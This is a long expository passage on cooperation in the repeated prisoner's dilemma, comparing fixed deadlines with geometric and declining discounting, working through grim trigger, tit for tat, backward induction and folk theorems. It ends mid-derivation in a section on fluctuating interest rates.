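# Cooperation in repeated games under a fixed deadline and under geometric discounting

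## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, discount functions and horizons

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation over multiple rounds and can see what everyone did in earlier rounds. The game played in each round is called the stage game. Repetition can change behaviour because it gives players something to lose. For example, a shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer gains once but loses that customer's future business. Whether this keeps the shopkeeper honest depends on how much the later rounds matter to the shopkeeper.

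The usual assumption is geometric discounting, under which each round has a fixed fraction of the weight of the round before it. Under step-function discounting, all rounds up to a known last one have equal weight and later rounds have none. Even when the total weight of future rounds is the same, the two assumptions can lead to opposite predictions about whether rational players will cooperate.

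### The stage game

The standard stage game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players with no binding agreement choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* illustrates these numbers with two construction firms that bid for city contracts. If both bid high, both earn good margins. If only one bids low, it wins the job, and if both bid low, they have a price war.

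If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, but if both players defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

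Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, are usually credited with the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession. The colleagues did not defect in every round, which seemed to contradict John Nash's equilibrium concept. In written comments on a draft, Nash pointed out that behaviour in a hundred-round game does not show that defection is irrational in a single round. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners after the experiment.

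### Strategies

In a repeated game, a player chooses a strategy rather than a single move. A strategy is a rule that gives a move (or a probability for each move) after every possible history of play, including histories that the rule itself would never produce. The number of possible strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds, though most of the theory of cooperation uses only three. Leaving random moves aside, *Repeated Games* counts 32 strategies for one player in a two-round prisoner's dilemma, and the same formula gives 2,097,152 for three rounds.

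A player using always defect defects in every round. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, and then defects for ever. If one player uses grim trigger and the other always defects, the grim trigger player gets 0 in the first round and the other gets 5, and each gets 1 in every later round. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous in the early 1980s, when it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised.

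Grim trigger and tit for tat respond differently to an opponent who cooperates in every round except the third. Over six rounds, a tit-for-tat player plays C, C, C, D, C, C (C for cooperation, D for defection), defecting only once in response. A grim-trigger player plays C, C, C, D, D, D and never returns to cooperation. The opponent's payoffs over those six rounds are 3, 3, 5, 0, 3, 3 against tit for tat and 3, 3, 5, 0, 0, 0 against grim trigger.

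### Weights, totals and averages

To compare streams of payoffs, a player needs a way to add them up. Plain addition fails if the game never ends, because 3 + 3 + 3 + … and 1 + 1 + 1 + … are both infinite. A discount function solves this problem by giving each round a nonnegative weight. The weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … have a finite sum.

With δ = 0.9, the geometric list begins

1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656, 0.590, 0.531, 0.478, 0.430, 0.387, 0.349, …

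and never reaches zero. The step list with horizon N = 10, the horizon being the last round that carries any weight, is

1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …

Both lists add up to 10, since the weights in the geometric list sum to 1/(1 − δ). But the geometric list has only about 6.5 of its 10 units in the first ten rounds. The other 3.5 are spread over all later rounds, where the step list has no weight.

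Like economists, researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that learn from rewards, use such lists to add up an endless stream. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) states the two conditions on the weights in this same general form. The step list appears as an example in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, where it turns the discounted value back into an ordinary average over the first m rounds.

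Another convention from the same field is that each weight is attached to a numbered round and doesn't change as play proceeds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this property time consistency. A player who has reached round 8 of the ten-round game therefore has two more rounds after it, not another ten.

The total payoff is the weighted sum

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

where u₁ is the payoff in round 1, and so on. The normalised payoff is that total divided by the sum of the weights, which puts it back on the scale of a single round. Permanent mutual cooperation has a total of 30 on either list, and a normalised payoff of 3. A player who always defects against grim trigger gets 5 in the first round, which has weight 1, and 1 in all the others, whose weights come to 9. The total is 14 and the normalised payoff 1.4, again on either list.

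For geometric weights, normalising means multiplying the total by 1 − δ. When a game with geometric weights also has a last round, Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, divide instead by the sum of the weights of its rounds. As δ approaches 1, their measure approaches the plain average, which is the step-function case.

Normalising divides any two payoff streams by the same number, so it never changes which one a player prefers, though it does change how large the difference between them looks. With equal weights on every round, an extra 2 points in one round raises the normalised payoff by 0.2 in a ten-round game and by 0.002 in a thousand-round game.

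### Impatience, or a game that may stop

There are two quite different explanations for the weights. One is that the player is impatient. A player with δ = 0.9 values a point in the next round at nine tenths of a point now, much as a lender who charges interest prefers money today.

In the other interpretation, the player is perfectly patient but the game may stop, so the weight of a round is the probability that play reaches it. Geometric weights with δ = 0.9 describe a game that always has a 90 per cent chance of continuing to another round, however many rounds have been played. The firms in *Repeated Games* play such a game, because after each contract there is a fixed chance that the city will announce another. The average length of the game is 1/(1 − δ), which is ten rounds here. The game will eventually end, but the players never know in advance that a round will be the last.

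The step list, read the same way, describes a fixed deadline. The chance of stopping is zero after each of the first nine rounds and 100 per cent after the tenth. The expected length is also ten rounds, so the two games differ only in what the players know about when the game will end.

For players who care about expected payoffs, discounting future payoffs and facing a constant chance that the game will end lead to the same calculation. The two can be combined, so a player who discounts by 0.95 in a game that continues with probability 0.95 behaves like one with δ of about 0.9. This equivalence dates back to the earliest work on the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash distinguished games of fixed length from games of indefinite length in his comments to Flood and Dresher, ten sentences of which survive as a footnote in their final report. He treated a fixed chance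 of ending and a fixed rate of interest as interchangeable, and he described grim trigger as an equilibrium of the indefinite game.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Two players who always defect are in Nash equilibrium for any list of weights, because a player who cooperates in some round gets 0 in that round instead of 1, and the other keeps defecting regardless.

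Two grim-trigger players with δ = 0.9 are also in Nash equilibrium. They cooperate in every round, which is worth 30 to each. A player who defects in round 1 gets 5 and then at most 1 per round, for the total of 14 worked out above, and defecting later is not profitable either. Whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on δ. *Repeated Games* calculates the normalised payoff from always defecting against grim trigger at two values of δ. It is 4 when δ = 1/4, which beats the 3 from cooperation, but only 2 when δ = 3/4.

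In games that unfold over time, Nash equilibrium requires strategies to be best replies only along the path that play actually takes. This is a weakness because an equilibrium can then rest on a threat that nobody would want to carry out, provided that the threat deters and so never has to be used. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium (1975), requires strategies to remain best replies to each other after every history, including histories that never occur.

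Tit for tat shows the difference between Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection. With δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium, since they cooperate throughout for a discounted total of 30 each and no other strategy gets more than 30 against tit for tat. Suppose the players are Ann and Ben, and Ann defects in round 1. If both then follow tit for tat, Ben defects in round 2 while Ann, copying his first move, cooperates. They swap moves in every round after that. Counted from round 2, Ben's payoffs are 5, 0, 5, 0, …, with a discounted total of about 26.3. If he ignored the defection and kept cooperating, Ann would cooperate too, and he would get 30. Ben does better by not punishing Ann, so the pair of strategies is not subgame-perfect.

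Grim trigger passes the test of subgame perfection that tit for tat fails. Once either player has defected, both are due to defect for ever, and each player's best reply to permanent defection is to defect too. This requires the rule to react to a defection by either player. If it reacted only to the other player's defections, a player who had just defected would have to cooperate in the next round against an opponent who had already begun permanent punishment, and would get 0 in that round instead of 1.

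### The folk theorem and the puzzle of the long finite game

Grim trigger sustains full cooperation, but patient players can also sustain many other outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved the best-known general result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Any pair of average payoffs that the stage game can produce, and that gives each player more than the worst the other can force on them, arises in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if δ is close enough to 1.

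In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst an opponent can do is defect, and a player can still get 1 per round by defecting too. The theorem therefore covers average payoffs of 3 each, 1.1 each, and some unequal payoffs. For example, if a public coin flip decides each round whether both players cooperate or only the second does, the first player averages 4 and the second 1.5. If both are patient enough, neither gains by deviating from this arrangement.

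The punishments in the proof are less drastic than grim trigger. After a deviation, both players hold each other to their worst payoffs for a set number of rounds and then return to the original plan. If either player deviates during the punishment, it restarts. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect for the set number of rounds and then cooperate again.

James Friedman had shown earlier that permanent reversion to an equilibrium of the stage game supports any payoffs better than that equilibrium's. In the prisoner's dilemma, his simpler threat supports the same payoffs as the later theorem, because the stage game's equilibrium payoff and the lowest payoff a player can be forced down to are both 1. The later theorem adds to his result in games where players can force one another below the equilibrium payoff. With three or more players it needs an extra condition, which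 rules out games where everybody's payoffs rise and fall together, since nobody can punish one player in those games without hurting the rest equally.

The theorem shows what is possible when players are patient, but it does not predict what they will do, because always defecting remains an equilibrium however close δ is to 1.

All of this concerns games without a known last round. Fudenberg and Maskin observe that when the horizon is fixed and finite, the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma has both players defecting in every round. Both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. They add that anecdotal and experimental evidence suggests cooperation is likely when the number of rounds is finite but large. Benoît and Krishna report that the mismatch between long finite games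 and infinite ones is called the "finite horizon paradox", and they trace much of the work on folk theorems to attempts to resolve it.

The two lists of weights give players the same stakes in round 1. A player with δ = 0.9 and a player with ten equally weighted rounds would each collect 30 from lasting cooperation and 14 from immediate betrayal. With δ = 0.999 and a thousand rounds, each would collect 3,000 from cooperation and 1,004 from betrayal. Lengthening the finite game raises the stakes at its start without limit, but it never adds a cooperative equilibrium. If a player has as much to lose at the start of a long finite game as in an endless one, why can cooperation be an equilibrium only in the endless game?

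## How the remaining future decides whether a threat works

The totals of 30 for lasting cooperation and 14 for immediate betrayal describe the choice in round 1. A player can also wait and defect in round 7, or in the last round, so grim trigger is an equilibrium only if its threat deters defection in every round. Whether it does so in a given round depends on how much the later rounds count relative to that one.

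### The remaining-weight test

Suppose Ann and Ben both use grim trigger and have cooperated up to round t, and Ann considers defecting now. She would get 5 instead of 3 in round t, a gain of 2. From the next round on Ben will defect whatever she does, so the best she can do is defect as well and get 1 per round instead of 3. That costs her 2 in every later round. Each amount counts with the weight of its round, so defecting brings her no profit if

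2 × wₜ ≤ 2 × (wₜ₊₁ + wₜ₊₂ + wₜ₊₃ + …)

The remaining-weight ratio at round t is the total weight of all later rounds divided by the weight of round t. Dividing both sides of the inequality by 2wₜ shows that, with these payoffs, the threat works in round t if the ratio is at least 1.

With other payoffs, the ratio must be at least the gain from defecting divided by the loss per later round. For example, if the payoff for mutual defection were 2 instead of 1, Ann would lose only 1 per round of punishment, and the ratio would have to be at least 2. The payoff of 0 for cooperating against a defector doesn't affect this minimum, because Ann never receives it when she defects.

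Checking one defection at a time is enough, because any strategy that departs from cooperation against grim trigger has a first defection, after which it can earn at most 1 per round. So two grim-trigger players are in Nash equilibrium exactly when the ratio is at least 1 in every round with positive weight.

They are then in subgame-perfect equilibrium too, since both would carry out the threat. Modica (2025), in *notes for repeated games*, proves the general result behind this, that playing an equilibrium of the stage game after every history is subgame-perfect, whether the game is finite or not. Under such play, the opponent's future moves don't depend on what a player does today, so the player may as well choose the best reply for today.

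The test also applies to strategies other than grim trigger. Ann can always get at least 1 per round by defecting, so no punishment can leave her with less than grim trigger does. If the ratio is below 1 in even one round, no Nash equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round.

When the weights are probabilities that play reaches each round, the ratio is the expected number of rounds still to come, given that the players have reached round t. Grim trigger works if this number is at least one in every round they reach.

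### Geometric weights

Under geometric discounting, the later rounds have weights δ, δ², δ³ and so on relative to the present one, which add up to δ/(1 − δ). This total is the same in every round, so a threat that deters defection in one round deters it in all of them. With δ = 0.9, for example, the total is 9 in round 1 and still 9 in round 5,000, if play gets that far.

The ratio reaches 1 at δ = 1/2, which is the threshold for grim trigger. At this threshold, defecting for ever against grim trigger gives a normalised payoff of 3, the same as cooperating. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the condition in a form that fits any payoffs. It sets mutual defection at 0, defecting against a cooperator at 1, and mutual cooperation at r, which lies between the two. Grim trigger is subgame-perfect if r + δ is at least 1. In the running example, the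 payoff from mutual cooperation is halfway between the mutual defection and temptation payoffs, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is again δ = 1/2.

If the players discount differently, the threat has to deter each of them separately. Suppose Ann has δ = 0.9 and Ben has δ = 0.4. Ben's ratio is 2/3, so he gains by defecting in round 1, however patient Ann is. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, starts from this requirement and examines what happens when the players are unsure of each other's discount factors.

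Below the threshold, some arrangements short of full cooperation may survive. Ann and Ben could take turns exploiting each other, under the threat that both will defect for ever if either breaks the pattern. The player due to get 0 in this round expects 0, 5, 0, 5, …, worth 5δ/(1 − δ²). Breaking the pattern gives 1 in every round, worth 1/(1 − δ). Keeping to the pattern is at least as good when δ is at least 1/4, so with δ = 0.4 the players can sustain turn-taking but not mutual cooperation. Whether this middle range exists depends on the payoffs. In an example with different payoffs, Fudenberg and Maskin find that below δ = 1/2 the only equilibrium is defection in every round, and that at exactly 1/2 grim trigger and many other equilibria appear at once.

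### Tit for tat needs more patience

A tit-for-tat player looks only at the opponent's last move, which makes the strategy easier to exploit than grim trigger. An opponent who has just cooperated is therefore in the same position as at the start of the game, since geometric discounting gives the remaining rounds the same relative weights. So there are only three replies to compare: always cooperating, always defecting, and defecting in every other round.

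| Reply to tit for tat | Payoffs | Total at δ = 0.6 | Total at δ = 2/3 | Total at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 7.5 | 9 | 30 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 6.5 | 7 | 14 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 7.8 | 9 | 26.3 |

Against tit for tat at δ = 0.6, always defecting earns less than cooperating, but alternating between defection and cooperation earns more. Over two rounds, alternating yields 5 and then 0, while cooperating yields 3 and 3. The alternating player gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in the next, so cooperating is at least as good only if 3δ ≥ 2. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, grim trigger can sustain cooperation but tit for tat cannot.

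The condition also depends on a different part of the future. Grim trigger ends cooperation in all later rounds, so their combined weight matters. An opponent who defects against tit for tat can restore cooperation by accepting a payoff of 0 in the next round. That payoff therefore matters here, as does whether the next round alone has at least two thirds of the weight of this one.

### A known last round

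With equal weights up to round N, the ratio at round t is the number of rounds left, N − t. Here it is for ten rounds, next to the geometric list with the same total weight:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, δ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Equal weights, N = 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two lists agree in round 1, which is why the stakes at the start of the two games are equal. After that the equal-weight ratio falls by 1 each round. It passes the test comfortably at first, passes with nothing to spare in round 9, and fails in round 10. Against a grim-trigger player, the best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for a total of 32 instead of 30. (Defecting from round 9 onwards gives 30, the same as cooperating to the end, because the ratio in round 9 is exactly 1.)

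Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, mentions two kinds of repeated game with inefficient equilibria: games with a commonly known finite length, and games of indefinite length whose players discount the future heavily. The test fails differently in each. Under heavy discounting, such as δ = 1/4, the ratio is 1/3 in every round, so the threat never works. With a known last round, the ratio can be very large for almost the entire game.

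Grim trigger is therefore not an equilibrium of the ten-round game. Nor is a modified strategy in which both players cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. The ratio of 1 in round 9 included what Ann could lose in round 10. If Ben will defect in round 10 whatever she does, she has nothing to lose there, so defecting in round 9 becomes profitable. If the strategy is changed again so that both players defect in rounds 9 and 10, defecting in round 8 becomes profitable for the same reason.

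### Backward induction

We can prove this observation by working backward from the last round to the first in any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the N-round game.

No rounds follow round N, so the players face the stage game on its own and both defect, whatever has happened before.

In round N − 1, both players know that they will each get 1 in the final round regardless of what they do now. Adding that 1 to every payoff gives the game they actually face over the last two rounds:

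| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Every payoff has gone up by the same amount, so defecting is still better by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. Both players therefore also defect in round N − 1 after every history.

The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If both players will defect in every round after t whatever happens in round t, later rounds add a constant to each player's payoffs in round t, so both defect in round t too. After N steps, this reasoning reaches round 1. Always defecting is subgame-perfect by Modica's result, so it is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

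The argument also holds when N is large. A game of ten million rounds takes ten million steps instead of ten, and each step is the one just described. Its last ten rounds are the same as the ten-round game, because the players have exactly ten equally weighted rounds left. Once both are certain to defect in those ten, the round before them becomes the last in which anything is undecided. Making the game longer raises the ratio in round 1 from 9 to 9,999,999. That ratio measures what Ann would lose if Ben's later cooperation depended on her behaviour now, but in equilibrium his later choices don't depend on it.

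### Nash equilibria that are not subgame-perfect

In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails even if players can make threats that they would not want to carry out. Subgame perfection rules out such threats, and in many games allowing them enlarges the set of Nash equilibria. The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma also has many Nash equilibria besides the one in which both players use the strategy of always defecting, but they all lead both players to defect in every round.

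The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of strategies that play exactly like always defecting when the opponent always defects. One defects in every round unless the other player cooperated in the fifteenth. Another cooperates only after it has itself cooperated twice. Neither condition is ever met against such an opponent, so the payoffs are also the same. The two strategies differ from each other and from always defecting only in what they prescribe after histories that don't occur in these pairings.

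To see that no player ever actually cooperates in a Nash equilibrium, suppose one did. Because the game is finite, there is a last round, k, in which somebody cooperates. Say Ann cooperates in round k (Ben may or may not). Both defect in every later round, and Ann gets 1 each time.

Ann can instead follow her old strategy before round k and defect from round k on. In round k she gains 2 if Ben cooperates and 1 if he defects. However Ben reacts, defecting always gets her at least 1 per round, so she does no worse than before in the later rounds. She therefore gains overall, so the original strategies were not a Nash equilibrium.

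The proof also covers strategies that leave some moves to chance. In that case k is the last round in which a player cooperates with positive probability after some history that can actually arise.

This version of the argument starts from the last round of cooperation, so it doesn't apply to an endless game in which the players cooperate forever. Harsher threats won't help before a deadline, because the worst Ben can do to Ann is hold her to 1 per round, and she will already get 1 in every round after the last cooperative one.

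### Geometric weights with a cut-off

The argument requires a last round with positive weight and weights that don't depend on what the players do, but the weights need not be equal. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the same induction to players who discount by a factor δ over a fixed number of rounds, and again both defect in every round.

If δ = 0.9 and the game stops after round 10, the ratio is about 5.5 in round 1, 3.7 in round 5 and 1.7 in round 8. It falls to 0.9 in round 9, which is too low, and to 0 in round 10. The test therefore fails in the last two rounds, whereas with equal weights it would fail only in the last.

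A later cut-off can make the stakes in the early rounds almost the same as in the endless game, but the game still has no cooperative equilibrium. The endless game has one, along with many other equilibria. If the game stops after round 100, the ratio in round 1 is 8.9997, compared with 9 in the endless game, and it stays above 1 through round 98. The cut-off removes less than 0.0003 from a total weight of 10.

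### A random length with a known maximum

People seldom know exactly how many times they will meet. This uncertainty can sustain cooperation only if the number of meetings has no upper limit.

Suppose the players set the length of the game by drawing a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and nobody sees the number until play stops. On the survival reading, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1 for round 10. The ratio is the expected number of rounds to come. It starts at 4.5 and falls by 0.5 each round, so it is 1 in round 8 and fails the test in rounds 9 and 10. Players who reach round 10 know it is the last, so both defect. Players in round 9 don't know whether there will be a tenth round, but they know that both would defect in it, so the induction continues as before.

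The argument needs only an upper bound on the number of rounds that is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this general observation to Gregory Kavka (1983) and its more mathematical form to John Carroll. For example, a shopkeeper cannot make more than one sale a second and won't live for a thousand years, so the shopkeeper and a regular customer can be sure that they will never do business more than 10¹² times. The argument therefore seems to rule out cooperation between any two people, since their lifespans limit how often they can interact.

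The encyclopedia's reply is that the example mixes two kinds of knowledge. In the standard model, the players know from the start the probability that the game continues after each round, so if any of those probabilities is zero, they know the first round at which that happens. The shopkeeper and the customer would then have to know today the moment of their last possible sale, for example noon on 10 June 2030. People much more commonly know only that some enormous number of rounds is out of reach, but that doesn't fit a model in which the players know every continuation probability. The reply leaves the proof intact but casts doubt on whether it describes shopkeepers.

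A game with a fixed chance of continuing, such as 90 per cent after every round, has no maximum length, so Kavka's argument doesn't apply to it. According to the encyclopedia, Becker and Cudd noticed that the induction can still start without a maximum length if the continuation probability changes over time and eventually becomes and stays very small. From some round on, the future is then worth too little to outweigh the gain from defecting. Both players defect from that round onwards, and cooperation in the earlier rounds unravels just as it does before a deadline. But here each player would have to work out exactly which round that is and expect the other to have worked it out too.

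### Why the conclusion seems implausible

In the game of ten million rounds, two players who always cooperate get 30,000,000 points each, while two who follow the only equilibrium path get 10,000,000 each. It is hard to believe that rational players would give up two thirds of the points they could have had because of a problem in the last round.

The centipede game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to Rosenthal, isolates the same difficulty. In one version, two players take turns removing one or two bills from a stack of one-dollar bills, keeping what they take, until somebody takes two or the stack is empty. With five bills, the player who moves fourth can take two and finish with 3 dollars, or take one and finish with 2. That player will take two, so the player who moves third should take two first, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move. The first player therefore takes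 two bills immediately, the second gets nothing, and three bills stay on the table, or 98 if the stack started with a hundred. This opening move occurs in every Nash equilibrium. According to the encyclopedia, experiments and common sense suggest that real players rarely do this, and that people in long repeated dilemmas of fixed length behave much as they do when the length is indeterminate, except in the final few rounds.

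One criticism of backward induction concerns what the players must believe about each other. To defect in round 1 because of backward induction, Ann must be certain that Ben is rational, that he is certain she is rational, and so on, through a chain of beliefs that gets longer with the number of rounds. She must also stay certain despite contrary evidence. Rabinowicz and others have pointed out that the induction works only if Ann would still expect Ben to defect in the next round after a long, unbroken run of mutual cooperation.

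Some philosophers, among them Brian Skyrms and Cristina Bicchieri, go further and argue that the standard assumptions about rationality may be self-defeating. If Ann cooperates in round 1, Ben has reason to doubt that she is the player the induction describes. He might then cooperate with her for most of the game. The assumptions would then imply both that Ann should always defect and that she would do better if she didn't.

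The proof for Nash equilibrium requires only that each strategy be a best reply to the other, so it avoids the long chain of beliefs about how the players reason about each other after surprising moves. But it assumes that each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy, and how two players would come to do that still needs to be explained.

Evolution could unravel cooperation from the last round backwards, even if no player knows anything about anyone's rationality. *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?*, a post on the discussion site Less Wrong, describes a population of tit-for-tat players in games with a finite maximum length. A variant that defects in the last possible round does slightly better and spreads. Once it is common, a variant that defects in the last two rounds does better still, and so on.

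A commenter answers with a game that has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round and a maximum of 10,000 rounds. The chance of ever reaching the last round is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A variant of tit for tat that defects only in that round would behave exactly like tit for tat for longer than the universe has existed, so selection could never favour it. A further comment describes a possible shortcut to defection. A strategy that plays tit for tat for 150 rounds and then only defects loses about one part in ten million, so it might become common by chance, and selection could then shorten the 150 rounds step by step. Whether this would happen depends on chance events that the equilibrium argument leaves out.

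The post's author accepts that a very remote maximum might never have any effect, but doubts that this explains human cooperation. People do recognise last meetings, yet a traveller who will never return to a restaurant still tends to leave a tip. If people cooperated only because last rounds are too rare for anyone to exploit, they should stop cooperating when they can see that a round is the last.

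This result depends entirely on a player being able to defect in the last round alone. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes an equilibrium concept that removes this option. Each player follows grim trigger with the same probability at every history, so a player who lowers that probability slightly in the last round must also lower it in every other round. The first defection is then about equally likely to come in any round, so the remaining-weight ratio only has to average at least 1 across the rounds. In a three-round game the ratios are 2, 1 and 0, which average exactly 1. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger meets this condition in every game of three or more rounds.

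This restores cooperation by assuming that players who can count the rounds cannot act on the count, which is a strong assumption about anyone who knows the deadline. If they can act on it, cooperation is not an equilibrium, however long the game is. In the game of ten million rounds, the deviation that rules out cooperation raises a player's total from 30,000,000 to 30,000,002.

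## Discount functions between the two, and horizons that move

Becker and Cudd noticed that cooperation can unravel even without a last round if the chance of continuing eventually becomes very small and stays that way. How small it has to be depends on the payoffs.

### An endless game that unravels

Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the players' patience declines. Each round has a factor of its own, and a round's weight is the previous round's weight multiplied by that factor. Under geometric discounting, every factor equals δ. In their example, the factor for round t is

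1/2 + γᵗ/2

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The factors decline towards 1/2 as the game goes on. Raising γ brings the factor of any given round as close to 1 as one likes, so the players can be extremely patient for a very long time, but the limit stays at 1/2.

In the stage game, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player cooperates, that player gets −3 and the other gets x. If x = 5, every equilibrium payoff is 0 for every γ. If x = 4 and γ is high enough, subgame-perfect equilibria can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they can guarantee for themselves.

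The remaining-weight ratio explains the difference. Defecting against grim trigger gains x − 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later one, so the ratio must be at least (x − 2)/2. This is 1.5 when x = 5 and 1 when x = 4. Late in the game, each round has about half the weight of the one before, and the later rounds together weigh about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 times as much as the present one. Every factor is slightly above 1/2, so the ratio stays above 1 but gets ever closer to it. With γ = 0.99, it develops as follows:

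| Round | 1 | 50 | 100 | 157 | 158 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining-weight ratio | 16.1 | 3.74 | 2.10 | 1.504 | 1.498 | 1.10 | 1.005 |

With x = 4, the threat works in every round. With x = 5, it works for the first 157 rounds and fails in every round after that. Raising γ to 0.999 postpones the first failure to round 1,607.

With x = 5, weaker forms of cooperation, such as taking turns, also fail, though this doesn't follow from the failure of grim trigger alone. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff in that round by 3 whatever the other does, from 5 to 2 or from 0 to −3. If both cooperate in the same round, each must expect at least 3 from later rounds in return, or 6 between them. Together they can earn at most 4 per round, so this requires a ratio of at least 1.5. From round 158 on, they therefore can't both cooperate in the same round.

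This leaves rounds in which only one of them cooperates, where their joint payoff is 5 − 3 = 2. The player who cooperates needs at least 3 from later rounds, and the other will not accept less than 0, so together they need at least 3. They can get at most 2 times the ratio from those rounds, so the ratio must again be at least 1.5. Leaving random moves aside, nobody cooperates after round 157 in any equilibrium. Round 157 is then in effect the last round, and backward induction rules out cooperation in that round and every earlier one.

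The weights are exactly the same when x = 4, where a folk theorem holds, so Benoît and Krishna reject the idea that declining factors simply turn an infinite game into a finite one. They conclude that classifying games as finite or infinite is of limited use for working out what players can sustain. The standard game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a threshold of 1, so grim trigger would sustain cooperation for ever with these weights.

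### Factors that fall to zero

If the factors fall to zero instead of 1/2, the ratio does too, and cooperation unravels in every prisoner's dilemma with only two moves. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, study such games, where the chance of another round might gradually vanish. Benoît and Krishna give the general reason for the unravelling. If the stage game has finitely many actions and a single equilibrium, then at every other combination of actions some player can gain at least a fixed amount c by deviating. Eventually the whole remaining game is worth less than c, so no threat can deter the deviation.

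The minimum gain c disappears if players can cooperate by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose a level of restraint between 0 and 1, as two firms might when they hold back output to keep prices up. A restraint of a lowers the player's own payoff by a² and raises the other player's by a. The only equilibrium of a single round is no restraint. Reducing restraint from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the player's own loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 but the other player's gain only from 0.1 to 0.01, so the temptation to cheat shrinks much faster than the benefit of cooperating. To sustain restraint a in every round, the players need a ratio of only a/(1 − a), which is 1 for a = 0.5 and about 0.01 for a = 0.01.

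When the factors keep falling, restraint has to fall with them, and a smaller amount of cooperation tomorrow is also a weaker incentive today. Whether any cooperation remains depends on how fast the factors fall. When they are tiny, almost all of the remaining weight is in the next round, so a rough condition for round t is

aₜ² ≤ δₜ₊₁ × aₜ₊₁

Restraint today can thus be at most the square root of δₜ₊₁aₜ₊₁. Tomorrow's restraint is subject to the same limit, which puts a second square root on the factor after that, and so on. The limit on restraint in round 1 therefore contains δ₂ to the power 1/2, δ₃ to the power 1/4, δ₄ to the power 1/8, and so on. Some restraint is possible only if this infinite product is greater than zero. Taking logarithms gives, apart from the numbering of the rounds, Bernheim and Dasgupta's exact condition:

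2⁻¹ ln δ₁ + 2⁻² ln δ₂ + 2⁻³ ln δ₃ + … > −∞

They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the existence of equilibria other than endless repetition of the stage-game equilibrium. The result applies to stage games that have smooth payoffs and an outcome that both players prefer to the equilibrium, and that meet some technical requirements.

Benoît and Krishna describe factors that meet the condition as declining "slowly", though the condition permits an extremely fast decline. Factors of exp(−1.9ᵗ) meet it, even though the factor for round 10 is already about 10⁻²⁶⁶, but factors of exp(−2ᵗ) decline too fast. They also show that if a long game with ordinary, patient discounting precedes the declining phase, the small amount of cooperation in that phase is enough for a folk theorem covering the whole game. The amounts at stake in the declining phase are minute, but they prevent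 the unravelling from starting.

### Factors that fluctuate

Patience can also rise and fall. A firm's discount factor, for example, depends on the interest rate, which fluctuates. In *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*, Dal Bó (2002) analyses N identical firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. At the start of each round, the firms see the factor by which they will discount the next round, then set their prices. The factors are independent random draws. If a firm undercuts the others, they all compete away their profits for ever.

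A firm that undercuts slightly takes the whole market, so it gains N − 1 times its usual profit for one round. The highest profit π that firms can sustain in a round with factor δ therefore satisfies

(N − 1)π ≤ δ/(1 − δ̄) × expected collusive profit per round

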